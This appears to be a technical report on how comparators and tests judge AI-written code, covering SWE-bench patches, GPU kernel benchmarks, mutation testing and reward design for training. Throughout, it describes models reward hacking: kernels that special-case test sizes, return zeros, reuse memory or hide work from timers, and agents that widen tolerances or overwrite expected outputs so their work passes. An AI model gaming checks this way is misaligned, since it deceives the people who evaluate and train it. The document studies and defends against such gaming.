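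Repairing the checkers helped less than improving the test inputs. On 1,000 problems that needed checkers, Shi and colleagues' repairs raised the acceptance rate for correct submissions from 95.5% to 96.6% and lowered the rate for incorrect submissions from 17.9% to 16.0%. New test inputs, aimed at the weaknesses of particular programs, then lowered the rate for incorrect submissions to 4.0%. Even with a perfect checker, a program that should find the shortest route but always chooses the one with the fewest towns will pass on any map where the two routes are the same.

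### Differences that a specification permits

JavaScript engines, which run the code in web pages, all follow one specification, but like the C standard, it leaves many details unspecified. For example, when a program reads the source text of a certain kind of function, the specification permits an engine to include or omit the function's name. Apple's engine includes it, while Google's and Mozilla's omit it.

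In *SmartOracle*, Srinivasan, Menzies and D'Amorim (2026) ran four engines on randomly altered programs for two days and found about 10,000 differences. They report that harmless differences can outnumber real bugs by more than 100 to 1. Engineers can write rules to filter out the harmless ones, but must update the rules whenever the specification changes.

SmartOracle uses a group of language-model agents to judge differences between engines. One isolates the code that causes a difference, another looks up the relevant part of the specification, and another looks for reasons to dismiss the finding. The agents can also run code on each engine. A coordinating agent then decides whether to report the difference as a bug or skip it.

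The system reported 37 of 44 known bugs (84%) from one earlier study, 12 of 16 (75%) from another, and 73% of 238 bugs that the lead author had labelled. It wrongly reported 24 of 136 harmless differences, a false-positive rate of 18%. Srinivasan and colleagues also used it to find eight new issues in current engines. The engines' developers had confirmed four and fixed one when the paper appeared.

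Suppose a test run finds 100 real bugs and 10,000 harmless differences. At the measured rates, SmartOracle would report 73 to 84 of the bugs and nearly 1,800 of the harmless differences, so more than 95% of its reports would be false alarms. Engineers would still have to read less than a fifth of the 10,100 findings.

The bugs that SmartOracle skips are the bigger concern for someone deciding whether to accept a new engine. If "skip" counted as a pass, the comparison would miss 16% to 27% of real faults. The tool is therefore better suited to shortening a list for human review than to accepting programs on its own.

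### When a patch differs from the human one

Many programming tasks have no specification as detailed as JavaScript's. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from Python projects. A coding agent writes a patch for each issue, and the benchmark accepts the patch if it passes tests written by the project's developers. The developers' own patch is available as a reference, but an agent may solve the issue differently.

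*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares 877 accepted patches from three agents with the human patches. Its tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff reruns each test 20 times with each patch to remove flaky tests.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%. The researchers inspected 77 of these:

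| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for a geometry library that, in a certain mode, rejected ordinary points because it mistook their coordinates for imaginary numbers. The agent turned off the check in that mode, so the library also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

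In one undecided case, a plotting library crashed when users tried to save a figure. The human patch and the agent's patch both fixed the crash, but the reloaded figure kept its link to the drawing surface only with the human patch. The issue did not mention this link, so the researchers could not say whether the agent's patch was wrong. A checker could not decide either, because nobody had written down the rule it should enforce.

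If the sample is typical, requiring a match with the human patch would reject about 74 wrong patches, 14 correct ones and 172 that nobody can judge from the issue. Ignoring the differences would accept all of them. After adding wrong patches found by other tests, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. The true share could be higher because the estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong and PatchDiff probably missed some differences.

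Half of the 22 wrong patches would have failed if the benchmark had run all of each project's tests, instead of only the test files that the developers changed with their fix. Running them all takes only more computing time and requires no decision about ambiguous behaviour.

### What each error costs in training

Tests that reject valid alternatives can favour agents that know the reference. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details missing from the task description. For example, one set of tests loads a function named *get_annotation*, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

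Another task's tests require a setting called *edit_only*, which the description does not specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned this setting in its written reasoning, apparently because it remembered the project's release notes. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to pass a problem's underspecified tests if they had seen the problem during training.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass.

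These audits concern evaluation. For training, Zheng and colleagues measured what false rejections cost. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from either exact comparison or model-written checkers. The table gives the percentage of problems it then solved at the first attempt on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark:

| Training | Version 5 | Version 6 |
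|---|---|---|
| None | 25.09 | 27.21 |
| 1,200 problems, exact comparison | 27.24 | 27.94 |
| 1,200 problems, checkers | 33.15 | 32.35 |
| 26,000 problems, exact comparison | 37.19 | 34.12 |
| 26,000 problems, checkers | 38.17 | 36.03 |

The smaller set contained only problems whose reference solutions failed the exact comparison, so the gain of 4 to 6 points there is close to a worst case for exact comparison. In the larger set, about one problem in ten needed a checker, and the gain was 1 to 2 points. The checkers were generated by DeepSeek-V3.2, which in the accuracy test produced checkers that accepted 13.5% of incorrect submissions. Replacing exact comparison therefore helped even though the new method probably rewarded some incorrect submissions.

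The experiment did not test whether exact comparison had taught the model to copy the reference's incidental behaviour. None of these studies varied how many wrong answers a checker accepts while keeping everything else fixed. Shi and colleagues came closest. Their model solved more LiveCodeBench problems after training with their adversarial inputs, but they changed the test inputs, so the result does not show how much a loose checker harms training. Wang and colleagues found gains of 0.7 to 2.6 points from training on their revised problems, but they changed both the inputs and the checkers.

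We therefore have to infer the relative harm of the two errors from how training works. In the route task, exact comparison gives no reward for a correct route through C. If the reference always picks the alphabetically first of several equal routes, the model may learn to do the same, which is harmless but useless. If the reference's choice is unpredictable, correct routes often get no reward and the model learns more slowly.

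A checker without the third condition does more harm, because it gives full reward to the direct road on every map that has one. The model can find this answer early, and further training with the same checker will reinforce it. So false acceptances are probably worse when a trivial answer is easy to find, while false rejections matter more when few correct answers match the reference.

If nobody can write a reliable checker, the designer can sometimes change the task so that only one answer is correct, for example by asking for the alphabetically first of the shortest routes. Exact comparison then works, but the candidate program must do extra work that may have no value unless users need its choices to match an existing program's. If neither approach is practical, leaving the task out of training is safer than loosening the comparison until correct programs pass.

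## Measuring what a comparator accepts and rejects

A designer can find out how often a comparator is wrong by running it on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. Reading the comparator's code is not enough, because its mistakes also depend on the test inputs.

Some reports of false acceptances give the miss rate, the share of wrong programs that the comparator accepts, and others give the share of accepted programs that are wrong. *KernelAudit* (2026) measures both for several checks of GPU kernels, using a stricter method to decide which kernels are correct. In five collections, that method classed 338 entries as wrong and 163 as correct. The checks accepted 43% to 81% of the wrong entries and rejected 9 to 21 of the correct ones. Of the entries they accepted, 50% to 64% were wrong. These shares are high partly because two thirds of all the entries were wrong.

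The stricter method was inconclusive for a fifth of the 716 entries in the full study, and the rates exclude these entries. An audit should report how many programs it could not classify, since the comparator may be least reliable on them.

Before starting, the auditor needs a written statement of the inputs that a program must handle. Without one, nobody can say whether a failure counts. The audit can then proceed in this order:

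1. Run programs that must fail, such as one that returns only zeros.
2. Run several correct programs by different authors, which must pass.
3. Insert deliberate faults into correct programs and count how many of each kind the comparator misses.
4. Take a sample of real candidates, both accepted and rejected, and check them by a slower method.

### Programs with known verdicts

Each program that must fail tests for a particular weakness:

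| Program that must fail | What it may mean if it passes |
|---|---|
| Returns all zeros | The tolerance is larger than the correct outputs |
| Returns a copy of its input | The inputs never require the program to change anything |
| Returns a constant, such as the average correct output | The output barely depends on the input |
| Returns its answer to the previous input | The test reuses inputs or memory |
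| Calculates in fp16 when the task requires fp32 | The tolerance permits a precision downgrade |

Submitting a copy of the input as the output would have exposed a fault in KernelBench before any agent found it. ReLU, one of the benchmark's operations, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, but the test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents Meta's revision of the benchmark, describes a ReLU kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that returns the array unchanged if it has exactly the size used in the test and otherwise runs a correct ReLU. The kernel passed the standard check and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

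Zeros can also pass because the correct answer is always zero. Zhang and colleagues looked for such problems by running each reference with three random seeds on four kinds of input. In three problems the output never changed. One reduces each row to a single number, subtracts the mean of that one number, which leaves zero, and applies GELU to the result. GPT-5.5's code returned zeros for all three and appeared to be 34 to 235 times as fast as the reference. No comparator can fix this, so they removed the problems.

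The correct programs should differ in ways that the task allows, such as the order of their additions. If one fails, the auditor should examine both the program and the comparator. Shah and Shrestha, in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, ran a verifier with twelve checks on seven of their own kernels that they believed were correct. It rejected one because the kernel did not test whether its input had the same number of channels as its weights. They added the missing test to the kernel and its reference, and then all seven passed.

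The verifier also rejected all nineteen deliberately broken kernels, so it clearly detects the faults it was built for. The seven passes are weaker evidence about false rejections, because six of those kernels had been used in setting the verifier's tolerances, and the check on other array sizes applied to only one of the seven. All seven also come from one family of neural-network operations, so they do not show how the verifier treats a correct softmax.

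Seven passes, even if fully independent, are weak evidence that a comparator reliably accepts correct programs, because one that wrongly rejects 35% of them would still accept seven in a row about 5% of the time (0.65⁷). To show with 95% confidence that the wrongful rejection rate is below 1%, a comparator must accept about 300 correct programs without rejecting any. Repeated runs of the same few kernels do not count toward the 300.

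The auditor can also use programs with known verdicts to compare kinds of test input. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, ran ten faulty kernels and sixteen correct ones on seven kinds of input, eight times each. Five of them gave these results:

| Test inputs | Faulty runs caught | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (128, 256 or 512) | 64% | 0% |
| A mixture of sizes | 71% | 0% |
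| Awkward sizes (1, 3 or 7) | 78% | 0% |
| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Extreme values, including NaN and infinity | 99% | 94% |

Extreme values seem the best at catching faults, but their catch rate has to be considered together with false rejections, because a comparator that rejected every output would catch every fault. The false rejections here came from a rule that treats any NaN in the output as a failure, even where the reference also returns NaN. The comparator should instead require NaN in the same positions as in the reference.

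Awkward sizes caught more faults than regular sizes. Regular sizes never exposed either of two softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row, while awkward sizes exposed one in 100% of runs and the other in 62%. However, awkward sizes alone caught an attention fault in only 25% of runs, compared with 50% for a mixture of regular and awkward sizes, so a test needs both.

For a numeric comparator, the auditor can also add errors of increasing size to a correct output and find the size at which the comparator starts to reject it. In Shah and Shrestha's main check of values, correct kernels had relative errors of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the smallest error they counted as a real fault was about 2 × 10⁻³. The check began to reject at 4 × 10⁻⁵, well away from both. Another of their checks, which they had deliberately relaxed, did not begin to reject until the added errors were almost as large as those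 of a faulty kernel.

### Injecting faults

A handful of broken programs shows whether a comparator has an obvious hole, but not how many faults it misses. For that, Du and colleagues used mutation analysis on KernelBench, working in five steps:

1. They needed source code to alter, and PyTorch's own kernels often come from closed libraries. A language model therefore wrote kernels for 188 problems in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. The researchers kept only kernels that matched the benchmark's reference.
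2. They wrote 124 rules that each make one small change, such as turning a plus sign into a minus or skipping the last step of a loop. Applying these rules everywhere they fitted produced 10,303 mutants.
3. They discarded 1,594 mutants that did not compile and 456 that compiled to the same program as the original or another mutant.
4. For each remaining mutant, they looked for an input on which it failed and the correct kernel passed. They found one for 7,384 mutants.
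5. They scored each check by the share of these 7,384 that it caught.

The fourth step left out 869 mutants. Some are harmless, such as those that only change which group of threads does which part of the work. Others may be harmful in a way that does not show in the outputs, such as writing past the end of an array into unused memory. Counting the 869 as misses would lower every check's score without showing which check is better.

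Compiling each mutant in the usual way took about 200 seconds, or 24 days for the whole set. A faster compiler reduced this to 84 milliseconds each, or about 15 minutes in total.

KernelBench's check, with five random inputs and both tolerances at 10⁻², missed 1,248 mutants, or 16.9%. The rate varied greatly by kind of fault (the paper's counts by kind add up to 22 fewer than the total):

| Kind of fault | Example | Mutants | Missed |
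|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus sign becomes a minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | The program swaps two axes of an array | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | A tie for the maximum goes to the last value, not the first | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | A loop skips its last element | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads no longer wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | The kernel rounds its result to fp16 | 271 | 78.6% |

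Arithmetic faults change nearly every output, so almost any input reveals them. Many boundary faults affect only the elements left over when an array does not divide evenly among the threads, and KernelBench's array sizes usually divide evenly. Synchronisation faults change the output only when threads finish in certain orders.

The overall miss rate depends on the mix of faults. Nearly half of these mutants are arithmetic because the rules for arithmetic fit so many lines of code. If all six kinds counted equally, the miss rate would be 28%. An audit should report each kind separately, and weight them only if there is evidence of which mistakes agents make.

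The miss rate for precision faults needs the most care to interpret, because 183 of the 271 precision mutants came from one rule, which rounds the output to fp16. The check missed 169 of those 183. Without that rule, the miss rate is about 50%. KernelBench's developers deliberately set the original tolerance to allow lower precision, so many of these mutants are not faults by their standard.

An average over problems can also hide wide variation. The check missed about 10% of mutants on the median problem, but 40% to 73% on the worst ones, mainly transposed convolutions and operations with long sums. In whole neural networks, later layers can hide an earlier fault. About 90% of the distinct mutants of VGG-19, an image-recognition network, survived the official inputs, compared with 11% for ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that normalises its values often. Some of the survivors may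 be harmless, because Du and colleagues searched less thoroughly for inputs that expose faults in networks.

Mutants may also differ from the mistakes in real candidates. Du and colleagues had a language model write optimised kernels for 60 problems. Of the three that were wrong, one did not compile, one had a boundary fault and one had a calculation fault. The mutation rules produce both kinds of fault, but two examples are too few to show that the mutants are realistic. The miss rates are most useful for comparing checks, and even a check that catches every mutant does not prove a kernel correct.

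### Faults seeded by hand

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, also by Sarkar, has a smaller main experiment, with nine faulty kernels and fifteen correct ones. The paper's own check classified all 24 correctly. Sarkar wrote the faults, basing them on mistakes that others had documented in model-written code, so the result shows which faults the check can catch but doesn't measure how often models make them.

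The paper also reports that the standard benchmark check passes all nine faulty kernels, but it is unclear whether Sarkar ran that check on each of them. The paper gives counts for the new check, such as 29 failures in 30 runs, but lists the benchmark result only as "pass", without an array size, a tolerance or a number of runs. The online demonstration of *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reproduces the effect for only three kinds of fault, rebuilt in NumPy.

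Some of the nine verdicts are plausible. For example, one faulty kernel multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of 0.01, which makes no difference if every input is positive. Other verdicts are implausible, such as the one on the kernel that doubles every GELU output. In Sarkar's own study of test inputs, every kind of input exposed this fault, including regular sizes with ordinary values. At least some of the benchmark verdicts therefore seem to be assumptions. An auditor should run the comparator on every faulty program, even where its verdict seems obvious.

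### More inputs and harsher inputs

KernelBench's developers found that testing on 100 random inputs gave the same verdicts as testing on five. Du and colleagues explain that many of the benchmark's inputs lie between 0 and 1, where some faults have no effect. Drawing more inputs from that range doesn't expose those faults. For example, deleting a ReLU changes nothing if none of its inputs is negative. A numerically stable softmax subtracts each row's largest number before taking exponentials, because in fp32 the exponential of a number above about 88 overflows. Deleting that subtraction also goes undetected when no input exceeds 1.

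Larger inputs reveal the missing step in softmax, but they can also make correct kernels fail. Du and colleagues tested sums of 4,096 terms with mixed signs. When they multiplied the inputs by more than about 300, a correct fp32 kernel exceeded KernelBench's tolerance. The cause is again cancellation, which keeps some outputs small while their rounding errors grow. Inputs that all have the same sign can be far larger before a correct kernel fails, because the output and the relative part of the tolerance grow with them.

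The safeguard is to run a correct kernel on every new input and discard the input if that kernel fails. Du and colleagues did this throughout, but with only one correct kernel per problem. Using several is better, because another correct kernel might add its numbers in a different order and fail on an input that the first one passed.

Guessing a safe range is unreliable. In an early version of their audit, Du and colleagues guessed a much larger input scaling than the one in *KernelBench-Verified*. Correct kernels failed, so their initial evidence was against a method that nobody had proposed. The published scaling multiplies inputs by only 3, which is safe.

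### Choosing inputs that catch more faults

Once the auditor has recorded which input exposes which mutant, choosing a good set of inputs is a standard problem. A simple method picks the input that catches the most mutants, then the one that catches the most of those remaining, and so on. To test whether the choice works for other faults, Du and colleagues also chose inputs using half of each problem's mutants and scored them on the other half:

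| Inputs per problem | All mutants caught | Held-out mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random (KernelBench) | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

One well-chosen input did better than five random ones. The best pair was usually an ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness, such as an array with a single very large value at the end. The ordinary input is still necessary. Ninety mutants failed only on ordinary random inputs, because a kernel that reads the wrong position in a mostly zero array usually reads another zero.

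The 100% figure is partly due to the researchers counting only mutants that some available input exposes. The held-out figures are more informative, but the held-out mutants come from the same 124 rules, so these figures do not show how the inputs would perform against a kind of mistake that no rule produces.

Language models can write the targeted inputs. Du and colleagues took 1,154 mutants that KernelBench's inputs had not caught and varied the information in the model's prompt. Given only a warning that tests may miss subtle bugs, the model wrote inputs that caught 43% of them. Given a list of fault kinds and the largest safe magnitudes, it wrote inputs that caught 61%, although it also wrote more inputs per problem. Given examples of the altered code, it wrote inputs that caught 57%, apparently because they targeted those examples and neglected other faults. A tester can therefore get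 useful inputs by giving a model a general list of likely faults.

### Auditing a stricter benchmark

*KernelBench-Verified* tests each kernel on the original inputs and on three copies with every value multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. It also uses a tighter tolerance of 10⁻³ for fp32. Du and colleagues tested these changes on 8,215 mutants, including some from whole networks. Together, the changes caught 8.5 percentage points more of the mutants than the official check did. The added inputs contributed 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance 4.5.

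The altered copies keep the original array sizes, so they cannot expose faults that appear only at other sizes. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that writing a kernel for one size is a legitimate way to make it fast because the compiler can plan the whole calculation in advance. Varying the size would also not have exposed the ReLU kernel that copies its input, since that kernel calculates correctly at every other size. Many of the missed boundary faults are harmless in a kernel that will only ever run at one size, but they are serious in a library function.

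Du and colleagues also tested a method that draws inputs across a million-fold range of magnitudes. It caught 86.2% of the mutants but rejected correct kernels 107 times. They meant it to reconstruct the method in *The Correctness Illusion*, but Sarkar's study of test inputs gives that tool's default range as −10 to 10. The 107 rejections are therefore weak evidence against Sarkar's tool, though they are good evidence against using very wide random ranges.

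Zhang and colleagues measured how their changes affected the results of seven language models. The best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, mostly because of the faster TF32 reference. On chains of operations, the new reference alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding hidden inputs reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. Hidden inputs had a larger effect on single operations, where they reduced the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 before the new reference reduced it to 0.90.

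Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁴. GPT-5.5 then solved 83% of the single-operation problems instead of 99%, and its average speedup on the problems it still solved rose from 0.90 to 1.25. They conclude that the stricter tolerance excludes valid kernels with long sums, which tend to be slow. This is plausible, but their supporting estimate of rounding error uses twice fp32's unit roundoff. With the correct value, the estimated error for a single sum of a million numbers is 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the stricter tolerance, although several sums in a row could still exceed it. Comparing the excluded kernels with a float64 reference would show how many were valid.

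### Wrong kernels that survived

After all these changes, 453 kernels still passed and were faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of each one. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and the researchers judged two of these legitimate and four to be hacks:

- A kernel for a loss function multiplied each prediction by the label for its row instead of its column. The output is an average over about a billion numbers, and on random data the two averages are almost equal.
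- Another kernel had to divide a vector made of 32 pieces by its length. It divided by √32 without measuring the length, which is right only if every piece has length one.
- A kernel for a network that reads a sequence started from zeros, while the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps the starting point hardly affects the output.
- A kernel for running products stopped as soon as the product reached zero and left the rest of the row at zero.

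The last of these is a doubtful case. Once a running product is zero, multiplying it by any finite number leaves it at zero, so the shortcut is wrong only if a later number is NaN or infinite. One of the two models also flagged the kernel as failing on inputs whose product never reaches zero, but on those inputs the kernel continues to the end of the row.

But four probably undercounts the wrong kernels. One model flagged eight more that the other did not, and the paper describes these as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions whose errors happened to fall within the tolerance. Adding them and leaving out the running product gives 11 wrong kernels, or 2.4% of the 453. This is still a small share, but the true share could be higher because the models read only the code and both could have missed the same mistake.

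After the researchers removed the test inputs and array sizes from the instructions for the four affected problems, the models wrote correct kernels. However, the comparator would still accept the old ones. To catch the wrong labels, for example, the test needs predictions that follow the labels column by column, so that using the row changes the average loss. Comparing the losses before averaging them would also catch the error.

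### An audit of accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha applied their verifier to 2,638 kernels from a public collection built to train kernel-writing models. The collection does not label kernels as correct, so they counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speedup. They also ran their own version of KernelBench's original check on every kernel. Their version agreed with the benchmark's code on 98.5% of the 1,030 kernels where they could compare the two.

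| | Passed the verifier | Failed the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Passed KernelBench's check | 985 | 1,487 |
| Failed KernelBench's check | 14 | 152 |

With KernelBench's fp32 tolerance tightened to 10⁻⁴, 1,263 kernels still passed its check but failed the verifier, so most of the disagreement does not come from the size of the tolerance.

A stricter check rejects everything a looser one rejects and more, so nearly all their disagreements should go one way, whether the extra rejections are right or wrong. Shah and Shrestha get this backwards when they argue that a merely stricter check would disagree with KernelBench's in both directions, and that the lopsided counts must therefore reflect a real blind spot.

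Better evidence comes from 31 disputed kernels that they examined by hand. They judged that 16 were broken, that the verdict on 8 depended on the choice of tolerance, and that 7 were outside the scope of the test. They chose the sample to cover every type of failure, so its proportions may not hold for all 1,487. Still, it suggests that many of the rejections are right and that a substantial minority are open to dispute.

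Their strongest claim avoids tolerances altogether. They report that 1,043 of the 2,638 kernels (39.5%) failed in a way that no tolerance could excuse:

| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| NaN or infinity not passed on as in the reference | 868 |
| Different output on repeated runs | 126 |
| Did not run | 62 |
| Returned memory that a later call overwrites | 25 |
| GPU error during the test | 16 |

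Some kernels failed in more than one way. Without the check on NaN and infinity, the total falls to 229 kernels, or 8.7%.

The check on repeated runs is also disputable. It requires identical bits from five runs, so it rejects correct kernels whose sums vary with thread timing, even if the task does not require reproducible output. Leaving out that check too would reduce the total to at most 103 kernels, or 3.9%. It is hard to defend these remaining kernels as correct. In one case, a matrix multiplication appeared to run four times as fast because it returned the same memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

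### Whether NaN and infinity were in scope

The part of the tolerance-free result above 8.7% depends on whether the kernels had to handle NaN and infinity. The verifier put these values in the inputs and required each kernel's output to contain them wherever the reference output did. Kernels can fail this test for ordinary reasons. For example, a common CUDA function for taking the larger of two numbers ignores NaN, so a ReLU kernel that uses it returns 0 where PyTorch returns NaN.

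Shah and Shrestha argue that the reference defines the task. Each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so if the module passes NaN on and the kernel does not, the replacement changes the program's behaviour. They add that when a faulty parameter made a model's values grow without limit during training, a NaN around step 250 led them to the mistake. A kernel that turned NaN into an ordinary number would have hidden the mistake.

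Zhang and colleagues treated the same behaviour more leniently. One of their two judges flagged 34 kernels that the other did not, mostly over NaN and similar special cases. They called these arguable correctness issues and did not count them as hacks. KernelBench's inputs contain no NaNs, and a program that removes NaNs earlier would never pass one to the kernel.

Each position is reasonable for a different purpose. Someone replacing a kernel in training code should require the new kernel to treat NaN as the original did, because engineers rely on that behavior to find faults. Someone measuring whether a model can write a softmax should not fail it over a requirement missing from the task description. An audit of existing kernels should report the result with and without the NaN check, because the kernels' authors can no longer be told the rule.

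Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 CUDA kernels that are marked as correct in an archive by Sakana AI. All 213 failed, mainly because the verifier tried 16-bit inputs on kernels designed only for fp32. With the precision checks removed, 43 failed, 37 of them at an array size other than the original. Only one kernel failed the verifier's main check of values. A team that runs the kernels only in fp32 and at the original sizes therefore has little reason to reject most of them, although none would suit a team that needs 16-bit inputs.

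## Keeping the comparator strict when agents train on it or can edit it

Training a model on a comparator's verdicts changes the programs the comparator receives. An agent that can edit the tests can also change the comparator.

### Tolerance as a budget

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write GPU kernels. A kernel that failed the correctness check earned nothing, and one that passed earned

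reward = 0.3 + (running time of the reference / running time of the kernel)

They also tried a fixed part of 1 instead of 0.3, but the model then optimized mainly for correctness and did little to improve speed.

Under this formula, a kernel that barely passes receives the same reward as an equally fast kernel with no error. The program with the highest reward is usually one that uses nearly all of the tolerance to gain speed. The table shows four invented programs for a task that permits a relative error of 1%. The last two columns show their rewards under a stricter limit of 0.2%, and under a penalty equal to twice the fraction of the 1% tolerance that each program uses.

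| Program | Error | Speedup | Reward | With a 0.2% limit | With a charge for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.0001% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 0.1% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 16-bit, small terms left out | 0.9% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 16-bit, more terms left out | 1.2% | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original formula, the third program earns the most. Either change makes the second program the best paid.

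Hiding the stricter limit from the model helps little if the limit affects the reward. The model can learn the limit from which kernels are rewarded, so it will exploit the smaller margin of error instead. A hidden comparison is more useful when it doesn't affect the reward. The trainers can run it on a sample of rewarded kernels, and if a growing share fails, the model is learning to exploit the tolerance.

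A penalty for error works only if it is the right size. If it were half the share of the tolerance used, instead of twice that share, the third program would win again. It also penalises correct programs, though usually not by much. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations, changed the rounding of nearly every calculation in the correct programs for 45 tasks. The changed programs used a median of 1.2% of the tolerance and at most 18%, while plausible bugs produced a median error about 1,600 times the tolerance. However, on one task a correct program could use about 60% of the tolerance, because the reference stopped solving its equations early. A penalty there would count against programs for being more accurate than the reference.

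The third option is to state the error budget in the task, as in the precision plans that Shi describes. The task might permit 16-bit multiplication but require the program to compute every term. The comparator's limit would then be based on the rounding errors of programs that follow these rules. An agent that uses the whole budget has done what the user asked. This is the best starting point for most tasks, and a penalty for error is worth adding only if the user would give up some speed to reduce the error.

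The margin above those rounding errors should be small. Lin and colleagues run the reference repeatedly on random inputs and set the absolute tolerance at 1.25 times the tolerance those runs require. This leaves an agent little room to exploit, but it may reject a correct kernel that has more rounding error than the reference.

### What kernel-training projects rewarded and saw

Other projects limit the reward for speed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, cap the speedup at 3. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes a reward of 0.4 for compiling, 1 for passing the numeric check and at most 1.5 for speed. Like *Kevin*, neither penalizes error within the tolerance. The cap matters when a wrong kernel passes. The next table applies the three formulas to a correct kernel and to a wrong one that is as fast as the softmax kernel that skipped nearly all of its work.

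| Formula | Correct, 1.5 times as fast | Wrong but accepted, 283 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| *Kevin*: 0.3 + speedup | 1.8 | 283.3 |
| *Dr. Kernel*: 1 + speedup, capped at 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| *AMDKernelVault*: 1.4 + speed bonus | 1.53 | 2.9 |

An uncapped reward also distorts what the model learns from its other attempts. In their simpler training runs, Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 kernels per problem, subtracted the average reward from each kernel's reward and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose one wrong kernel earns 283.3, eight correct ones earn 1.8 each and seven failures earn nothing. The wrong kernel's adjusted reward is about 3.9, while the correct kernels get −0.25 and the failures −0.27, so training would discourage the correct kernels almost as strongly as the failures.

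Baronio and colleagues report one failure of the output comparison. Kernels that computed only part of their output could still pass because the reference's memory was reused, a problem METR also suspected. The researchers fixed this by running the candidate before the reference, but they do not say how many kernels had passed this way.

In their other examples, the model called existing libraries by copying the PyTorch reference, inheriting its code, or writing a broken kernel with PyTorch as a fallback. The output was correct in each case, so a stricter comparison of outputs would not have helped. The researchers instead gave zero reward to any kernel whose code contained the forbidden calls. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists similar tricks, such as running a kernel and ignoring its result.

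The hacking rates in *Dr. Kernel* also mostly measure how often a candidate never runs a kernel of its own, rather than how often its output is wrong. Liu and colleagues check for this and count such candidates as incorrect. During training, the share of these hacks fell from about 20% to 3% on one set of problems. Without this check, the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps. But a kernel that runs and returns slightly wrong numbers passes the check, and neither project reports how often that happened.

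Lin and colleagues give the best figures by type of exploit, though their agents were optimising kernels, not being trained on the verdicts. Precision downgrades made up 44% of the submissions that the researchers flagged. Most of the others interfered with the timing functions, hid work from the timer or returned stored results. A training project that checks only for library calls and unused kernels could therefore miss a large share of the exploits.

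### Tests that agents write or change

An agent that writes its own tests can loosen the comparison in three ways. Suppose it rewrites a pricing routine and finds that the new prices differ from the old ones by up to €0.03.

- It can choose the tolerance after seeing the error. A new test that allows €0.05 is certain to pass, so passing is no evidence that the routine is right.
- It can widen an existing tolerance. If the old test allowed €0.01, raising the limit to €0.05 clears the failure.
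- It can update the stored expected outputs. Many test tools have a command that replaces them with whatever the program now prints, after which the candidate serves as its own reference. Even a tolerance of zero then passes, however large the error.

Any of these changes may be right, since the old prices may have been wrong or the limit too strict for correct rounding. But the agent should not decide whether they are from its own output alone.

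Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured how often such checks go wrong. They gave agents 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The agents could write and run their own tests before submitting a program, which the researchers then compared with a reference. Of 926 submissions, 249 failed. Language models read the records of these 249 and classified the weaknesses in the agents' checking, often finding several in one run:

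| Weakness | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| The tests covered too few cases | 73.1% |
| The tests checked only general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| The tests and the program shared an assumption or error | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit a discrepancy | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the program after testing and did not retest it | 6.0% |
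| The checks were too loose to detect meaningful errors | 4.4% |

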